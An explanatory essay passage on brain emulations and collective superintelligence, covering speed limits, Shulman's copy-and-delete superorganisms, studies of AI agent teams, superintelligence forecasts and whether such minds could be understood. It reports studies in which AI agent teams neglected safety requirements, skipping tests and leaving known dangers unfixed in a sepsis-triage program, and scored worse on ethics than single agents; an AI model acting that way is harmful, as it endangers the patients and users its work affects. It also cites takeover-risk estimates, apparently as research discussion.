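A fast emulation would also spend much of its subjective time waiting. Suppose it runs a million times faster than a person and sends a request over a network that takes 0.1 seconds to answer. The emulation would experience that delay as 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If it asked a person a question and the reply took a minute, it would experience the wait as almost two years.

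An emulation's computers would also seem slow to it. At a million-fold speedup, a processor that runs three billion steps a second would carry out only 3,000 per subjective second, about the pace of the first electronic computers. An emulated programmer could write code quickly but then wait subjective weeks for a short test to finish. Training a large AI model would take as many calendar months as it does now.

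These delays limit how much a project gains from faster thinking. Take a ten-year research project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If the researchers think a thousand times faster, the nine years of thinking shrink to a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year. The project finishes about 9.9 times sooner. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then:

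overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 5 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 500 | 999 |

For the 90% project, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up saves only about three days. Running fewer experiments would save far more time. A mind with years of subjective time to plan each experiment might need only half as many, which would make the project about twenty times faster than the original. The formula treats the waiting time as fixed, so it probably understates what a fast mind could achieve by planning carefully.

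### What speed alone can achieve

Mathematics would gain the most from faster thinking, because it needs few experiments. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed would do the same work in about six hours. If it could produce a proof of that depth every day, it would achieve more than any mathematician in history, even if it thought no better than Wiles.

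*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, since it can do the members' jobs one after another. It raises one objection, that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast mind could vary its approach over time. This reply is more convincing for knowledge than for approaches. At ten thousand times normal speed, a four-year degree takes three and a half hours, so the mind could study every relevant field, but people who try to think like a rival usually keep many of their own blind spots.

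The case against relying on speed is that running a mind faster doesn't change how it thinks. If a problem needs an idea that the emulated person would never have, they just get stuck sooner. In a 2009 piece for Edge, Bostrom suggests that better mental architecture and learning algorithms "may be even more important" than processing power and memory.

Long subjective lifetimes cause another problem. We have no evidence that a person who does good work for forty years could keep doing it for 900. Their memory might fill up, or they might become too attached to their early ideas. The operators could restart the emulation from an earlier saved state, but it would then have to relearn its later discoveries from notes.

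The two sides are partly using different tests for superintelligence. One is whether a mind can get vastly more done in a year than any person could, and a thousandfold speed-up is enough to pass it in fields that consist mostly of thinking. The other is whether a mind can solve problems that no human could solve in any amount of time, and speed doesn't help with that. The first test matters more in practice, because completing a century of theoretical physics in five weeks would transform the field even if humans could eventually have done the same work.

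A fivefold speed-up, the maximum in the 2026 estimate for current hardware, would not pass either test or meet Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence. A small team already does five years of one person's work in a year. Until much faster machines exist, emulations could greatly outperform people only by working together in large numbers.

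## Networks of copied minds, and what studies of groups show

A team of emulations could work in ways that no human team can. If an emulated engineer had just learned a project, the operators could run fifty copies who knew it equally well. The operators could also start a copy on a risky approach, keep it if the approach worked and delete it if not. They could run every member at the same speed, so nobody waited for a slower colleague, and examine a member's emulated brain directly for signs of disloyalty. The copies might also exchange memories without putting them into words.

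To be a collective superintelligence, a group of copied minds would still have to divide its work, share what its members learned, and catch their mistakes.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. The term "superorganism" comes from biology, where it describes colonies of ants and other social insects.

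People work much better at some moments than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted. Operators could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best, and use it as the starting point for the next round. Both methods require emulations that accept deletion.

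Deleting copies after a short time would also keep the group loyal, because each copy would have little chance to change its values. A superorganism could then staff a whole bureaucracy with copies whose motives it had already tested.

In a highly competitive market, even a small advantage would let a superorganism outbid other emulations for computers, and those that insisted on surviving could no longer afford the hardware they run on. A country could ban superorganisms, but its economy might then fall behind those of countries that allowed them.

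Shulman expects some people to accept these terms. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Giving that answer is very different from agreeing to be deleted, but a few willing people would be enough, since operators could copy them without limit.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that contracts could deliver most of these gains. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would run for an hour. Hanson also points out that successful organisations enforce shared values on small scales, as in a team or firm, but much less across a nation. Shared values may not be enough, because "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

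The objection about contracts is strong, because whoever controls the computer can enforce the agreement. Hanson's point about learning is even stronger. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that keeps restarting from one saved state loses much of what its members learn. Hanson does expect workers in the same trade to be copies of one highly trained emulation, and to cooperate somewhat better because of it. That would make superorganisms about as large as a profession, much smaller than the world-spanning groups that Shulman considers possible.

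### Hanson's emulation economy

Shulman took the economics from Hanson, who had written about an emulation economy since 1994 and later wrote a book about it, *The Age of Em* (2016). Suppose a skilled emulation earns $50 an hour and its hardware costs $10 an hour to run. Anyone who runs another copy makes $40 an hour, so owners keep copying. The extra workers push wages down, and their demand for hardware pushes its price up, until emulations earn just enough to pay for their own computers. People who compete with them for jobs may then earn too little to live on.

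Employers would mostly copy the best workers. As Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds*, a worker who was 0.1% better than the next best could end up with every job in a field. Hanson's example is contract law, where copies of one person might make up a large part of the profession.

According to Shulman's summary of such models, the economy might double every few weeks or less, compared with roughly every twenty years for the world economy now, because the number of workers would grow as fast as the number of computers.

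The main difficulty is building the computers. To double output in a few weeks, factories would have to produce as many chips and power stations in that time as already existed, and faster thinking would not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Even in the current boom, sales of AI computing power take about nine months to double. The wage argument also applies only once emulations are cheap. At the $40,000 an hour estimated for today's hardware, hardly anyone would copy one for ordinary work.

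Wages might not fall to the cost of hardware either. Shulman notes that a superorganism could limit its copying to keep its earnings high, much as a software company refuses to give its product away.

### Joining brains directly

Both of these accounts assume that emulations stay separate and talk to one another, but Sotala and Valpola consider joining them. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and when surgeons cut it, each half has its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose doing the reverse, making enough connections between two brains to turn them into one mind.

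Linking living brains this way is far off, since it would probably take millions of connections and the implants they describe had at most about a hundred. In software, connecting neurons in two different emulations might be no harder than connecting two neurons in the same one. A single fast data-centre cable could also handle the traffic. If 250 million fibres each carried five four-byte signals a second, the link would carry five billion bytes a second.

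The benefit would be largest for people who know different things. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

But brains have no common format for their concepts, as Bostrom noted, so each would have to learn to interpret the other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need months or years to integrate with an artificial extension, and an emulation could learn this way only if researchers had worked out how to reproduce the brain's plasticity. Copies of one person would have less to learn, but they would also have the least new information to share. Nobody knows how to keep a merged mind sane, and Sotala and Valpola deliberately leave out most such practical problems.

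Unlike talking, merging might also stop minds from working in parallel. Sotala and Valpola think directly joined brains would probably have a single focus of attention, so ten merged engineers might become one very well-informed engineer. They suggest that an artificial cortex could run several trains of thought over one shared memory, but this is even more speculative.

### Evidence from human groups

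Emulations would begin as people, so we can look for evidence in research on human teams. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking evenly.

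Others have struggled to reproduce this. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Taking turns did not have the predicted effect. In 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled data from more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

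A group of copied geniuses would have a large advantage if Bates and Gupta are right and a smaller one if Woolley is. But a general factor of group intelligence shows only that some groups are consistently better than others, and even the better groups may not beat their best members.

Experiments with "hidden profiles" test whether groups pool what their members know. The experimenter gives everyone facts that point to the wrong choice, and divides the facts that point to the right one so that only one member holds each. Human groups tend to discuss what they all know already and choose wrongly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the same problem in groups of four AI agents. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was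 right almost every time.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six kinds of work, giving each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. They tried four ways of organising a team, and the table gives the worst and best results.

| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
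|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can study a company's legal filings while another reads the news. But in Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see.

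Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the losses from coordination outweighed the gains still available. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the threshold may differ for newer models.

Giving a team only as much computing power as a single agent is a demanding test for the team, and arguably the wrong test for emulations. An AI company can often use extra computing power to let one agent work for longer, but extra chips soon stop making an emulation faster and can then only run more copies.

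With larger budgets, teams of agents have completed projects that would take one agent far longer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. In 11 days, dozens of agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after they began using a shared map of the theorems to choose what to prove next.

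In a more direct comparison, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. But roughly half of the group's discoveries were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used similar amounts of computing per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to look.

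### Duplicated work and the cost of talking

Identical agents tend to make identical choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group was asked to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The growth models represent this kind of duplication with λ.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured how much capacity can go unused when copies make the same choice. Nine agents each had one job to run and chose between a server with room for six jobs and another with room for two. When the researchers showed the agents that the larger server had recovered from a failure, and told them that such a recovery would last, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in every one of 24 runs.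 Six jobs finished in each run, although eight could have finished if two agents had chosen the smaller server.

Every agent already knew that the server was working, so more information would not have helped. With two other models, giving each agent a different number without saying what it was for did help. The agents spread out and finished more jobs. Operators of emulations could try something similar, or simply assign the work.

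Talking can prevent duplication, but the time it takes rises quickly as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If each of a thousand copies spent one minute a day listening to every other copy, each would spend nearly 17 hours a day listening. A manager can reduce the load by passing on summaries, though summaries leave things out. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination overhead was 285% of a single agent's effort in teams with a central coordinator, and 515% when the members also talked among themselves. The coordinator was still useful because it caught many errors before they spread.

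### Problems that nobody takes on

Teams can also fail because each member leaves a problem to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, which was impossible with the data provided. In one setup a single agent did all the work, and in the other a manager divided it among eight coders.

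With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger if they found one. These differences in behaviour accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with authority to change anyone's code.

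Because the two goals conflict, this experiment measures a team's preference between them more than its capability. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The size of the effect is also unpredictable. On a second task in Srinivasan and colleagues' study, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. Still, the agents in the sepsis task were copies of one model, with the same training and a common goal, so their result is good support for Hanson's remark that shared values do not guarantee coordination.

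Copies in Hanson's economy might instead work for different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents in that position. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. With a separate agent for each researcher, the team achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

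Better organisation recovered much of the lost performance. Teams serving four or eight researchers outperformed the single agent when they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, while a single agent without those instructions scored 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues found that the remedies differed between settings, so a group of emulations might have to find its own by trial and error.

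### Why a thousand copies can be wrong together

A large group can correct its members' mistakes if they make different ones. Copies of one mind often make the same ones.

Suppose a thousand copies of an expert vote on yes-or-no questions. On nine questions out of ten, each copy is right 95% of the time, and its errors are random. The tenth question falls in a blind spot, perhaps because the expert learned something false as a student, and each copy is right only 5% of the time.

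One copy working alone gets 86% of the questions right. When a thousand copies vote, their random slips cancel out, so they get nearly all the ordinary questions right. But their lucky guesses also cancel out, so they get nearly all the questions in their shared blind spot wrong. They score 90% overall, and a million copies would do no better. Three experts, each 86% accurate but with unrelated errors, would score about 95% by majority vote. If an expert without the blind spot joined the thousand copies and answered a blind-spot question correctly, the vote would typically still be 950 to 51 for the wrong answer.

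Numerical estimates have the same problem. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n estimates is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the estimates of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and adding more copies cannot make it more accurate than that.

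This is a problem for Hanson's economy. If employers each copied the best worker in a field, the whole profession would share one person's blind spots, even though each employer's choice was sensible. Training the copies differently would help with some errors, but it might not correct a mistaken belief that the original had held since childhood. Employers would do better to include copies of several people, even if some were slightly less productive.

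An outside check works no matter how similar the copies are. The software that checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have rejected a faulty step even if every agent had believed it. Groups of copies should therefore be most reliable in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the work, and least reliable on questions where the only check is another copy's opinion.

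### AI agents as stand-ins for emulations

AI agents are the closest available substitute for emulations because operators already copy, connect and delete them. Shulman drew the same parallel in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, which applied the superorganism argument to intelligent software in general.

But some of the agents' failures may come from how companies train them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents learn to follow their instructions closely, so a coding agent that ignores a danger outside its assigned task is partly doing what it was trained to do. An emulated engineer would bring years of experience working with other people. It could also remember a project for months, if it could learn at all, whereas the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem needed an outside record to keep track.

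In other ways, agents probably make cooperation look too easy. Unlike agents, an emulation might need to be persuaded to accept deletion, and it might get bored or resent a colleague's promotion, because people do.

The exact figures are a poor guide to emulations because they vary so much between models. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, agents running older models abandoned much of their work because their changes conflicted. Agents running some newer models avoided conflict by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their changes, though every group's game was bad.

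The calculations about crowded servers, conversations and shared errors apply to any kind of mind. Emulations are most likely to repeat the behavioural failures that both people and AI agents show. Human groups overlook facts that only one member knows, and bystanders in an emergency often leave it to someone else to act. A copied person would start with both habits.

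## Forecasts of which route comes first

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several well-known forecasters to move their dates for the AI route much earlier. Emulation has had no comparable surprise, and even an optimistic date for the first emulated human brain is in the late 2040s.

### Dates for the AI route

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

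AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields to study. Patel answers that AI companies can manage without these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, but a company can profit from a training method that works even if nobody knows why.

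That is a good argument about the part of AI research that a computer can score. But testing a new training method at full scale ties up far more chips than checking a proof does, so an AI researcher cannot try nearly as many ideas as an AI mathematician.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gives a nearer date. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He also thinks the risk of an AI takeover within that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. The forecast is also a warning, since he wants companies to pause. Because it assumes no slowdown, it would not be wrong if they paused and no superintelligence appeared.

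The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development. On 10 November the group published new dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

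Their simplest projections, which extend recent trends, have the superhuman researcher arriving between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's estimates. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

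In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is not evidence about the next step, because an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training, so this explanation is still open.

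In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also considers many of the revisions overdue, because the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips and data could make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. This view is consistent with the wide uncertainty in the estimates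 of research returns that Erdil helped produce.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so at least part of their disagreement should be settled soon.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they do not offer a competing date. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of social change. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. This is a strong reason to expect the effects of superintelligence to lag behind its creation, but a weaker reason to expect its creation to be late, because a company does not need hospitals or regulators to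 change before it trains its next model. Their better argument about when superintelligence will be created is that AI is weak at open-ended research.

These revisions are not independent. Patel cites METR's assessment, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest influence on their new dates. When several people revise their forecasts because of one document, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that document, most of which Anthropic redacted.

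### What surveys of researchers can add

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026) is the most recent survey of AI researchers about an intelligence explosion. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities. It defines an explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially. The researchers disagreed about whether this would happen, when, and how dangerous it would be.

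Twenty-five interviews can reveal people's reasons but not how common each view is. The definition of an explosion is also looser than some in the mathematical models, because it includes exponential growth.

Prominent people now support the idea, or are at least willing to discuss it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its authors.

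The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel of experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The resulting figure from late 2025, 23%, has been widely quoted as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question did not ask for that chance. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%.

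Older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers the largest, which 2,778 authors from top AI conferences answered in autumn 2023, before reasoning models or capable coding agents existed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8% (METR 2025). When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave median forecasts of 20.5% and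 18%.

Those numbers look low given METR's later measurement, which compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that earlier period was already one and a half times as fast as from 2018 to 2024, a doubling would reach the threefold rate. But the forecasts could still prove accurate, because METR measured benchmark scores at one company, not effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last for two full years ending before 2029.

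The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. When it published its scenario in April 2025, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for the crucial developments, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the end of 2025, AI was also contributing less to research than predicted.

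In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. By their reading of METR's figures, AI did reach that speedup by November, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

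Either the model was badly wrong or the 1.7 figure is too high. If AI accounted for 80% of METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which covers all developers, its contribution would be only about 1.3-fold.

Forecasts of particular test scores are easier to check. The first row of the table comes from the *AI 2027* scenario. The second is the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The third comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

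| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 71 hours by June |

The experts had not expected a score of 33% on the hard programming problems until the end of 2030. The time-horizon result is less certain than it looks, because the low end of METR's interval was 13 hours, but by March Cotra considered the January forecast much too cautious.

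Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Some of their boldest predictions were less accurate. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's prediction of AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not come true. Dario Amodei predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, so there is another year for his prediction to come true.

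This record is a reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no forecast of superintelligence has come true yet, and only a few months ago several of the people now predicting it for 2027 expected it later.

### Dates for emulation

Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives dates and budgets that depend on each stage succeeding before the next begins.

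| Brain | Optimistic date | Rough cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | $100 million | not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion | 10 years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

Schons says the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much. With the longest delay, the first human emulation would arrive near the end of the century.

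Better AI might not bring these dates much closer. It can trace neurons in images, but Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps. People or robots still have to handle brain tissue, and chemistry limits how fast much of that work can go.

Even if human-level AI already existed and did all the design and analysis, one 2026 estimate puts the first human emulation about a year or more away. Researchers would first have to measure how neurons change as they learn, and neurons grown for these experiments take one to three months to mature. They would then have to test the whole process on mice, because scanning destroys the brain. If they scanned a person and later found they had missed an important molecule, they could not scan that brain again. Preparing the human tissue would take several more weeks.

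If everything worked the first time, the sequence might take six months and about $10 billion of equipment. A year or longer seems more realistic, particularly because testing whether an emulated mouse remembers something for six months requires comparing it with a real mouse, which cannot be sped up.

### Why emulation research might produce AI first

Current forecasts fairly clearly put self-improving AI first. Even Erdil's median date for full automation is several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The first emulation would also run at around human speed at best, so superintelligence by this route would take longer. The two routes look close only if human-level AI arrives around 2047, the date from the 2023 survey.

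Bostrom expects the same order even if neuroscience advances quickly, because research on the brain can inspire AI before it produces an emulation. For example, researchers based the layers of simple detectors in image-recognition networks on studies of the visual cortex, decades before anyone mapped a cubic millimetre of it. Bostrom calls this kind of link "technology coupling" and warns that a push for emulation could produce brain-inspired AI instead.

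The link between the two routes could be strongest just before emulation succeeds, once researchers have worked out the rules by which synapses change. Brains learn from far fewer examples than language models need, so AI companies would have good reason to try those rules in their own systems, and they could do so without scanning anyone's brain.

The 2026 estimate suggests that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring human-level AI only about a day closer.

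### What could put emulation ahead

AI progress could stall, but for emulation to come first on Schons's dates, the stall would have to last into the late 2040s, and probably longer, while neuroscience continued at full speed. A shortage of chips or money that stalled AI might also slow emulation.

Governments could also halt AI development. If they halted it at today's level, emulation researchers would need decades to succeed. If they waited until human-level AI existed and then allowed its use for neuroscience, a year or two might be enough, but the halt would have to last that long. A halt with a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a year.

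Far more money would help with some parts of emulation research, which probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. A large budget could pay for the 16,000 or so microscopes needed to scan a human brain in a year. It might not be enough to find out how neurons learn, because nobody knows how many measurements that would take. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion but might still be too few.

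## Arguments over whether a superintelligence could be understood

Whichever route came first, people would have to decide how far to trust a mind more capable than their own. That would depend partly on how well they understood it, which could mean any of five things:

- knowing its goals
- predicting its next action
- following the reasoning behind that action
- understanding its products, such as a proof or the design of a machine
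- knowing its inner workings, meaning how its code, circuits or neurons produce its behaviour

People can know a system's goal and how it works without being able to predict what it will do. IBM's programmers knew the goal and inner workings of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but they could not predict its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves themselves.

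Deep Blue's wins were easy to understand, since any club player can recognise checkmate, but its reasoning was harder to follow. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before the checkmate. If there are three possible replies each time, checking the whole argument would mean following up to 177,147 lines of play.

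### Predicting the result without the steps

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares watching a chess champion to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict the destination, knowing only that the friend wants to get there and can plan and knows the city well enough to do so. A commenter adds that this isn't mysterious, because nobody can say when a thermostat will switch the heating on next week, which depends on the weather, but the room will still be at 20°C.

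Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your estimates. You then assign the same probabilities to either player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent because it probably exploits something you missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

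In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy turns the point about Deep Blue into a proof by contradiction. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction by an unaided person. Someone with Deep Blue's code and unlimited time and paper could calculate its every move by hand without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that people could make partial predictions that are better than guesswork.

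How useful those predictions are depends on whether we know the superintelligence's goal. Even if we didn't, we could still recognise some of what it was doing. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables, which we could guess were there to carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that we could roughly predict what kind of world a superintelligence would create from its values, and that its creators could influence those values. The second claim is weaker, because the creators might fail to give it the values they intended.

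How much of the world the system can act on also matters. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the outside world would have no such boundary. It could also use facts that people had not yet discovered. People in the tenth century could not have listed the weapons of the twentieth, even though they had the same kind of brain as the people who built them.

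### Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, replying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge later described science-fiction writers as the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought the change would be as great as that from animals to people.

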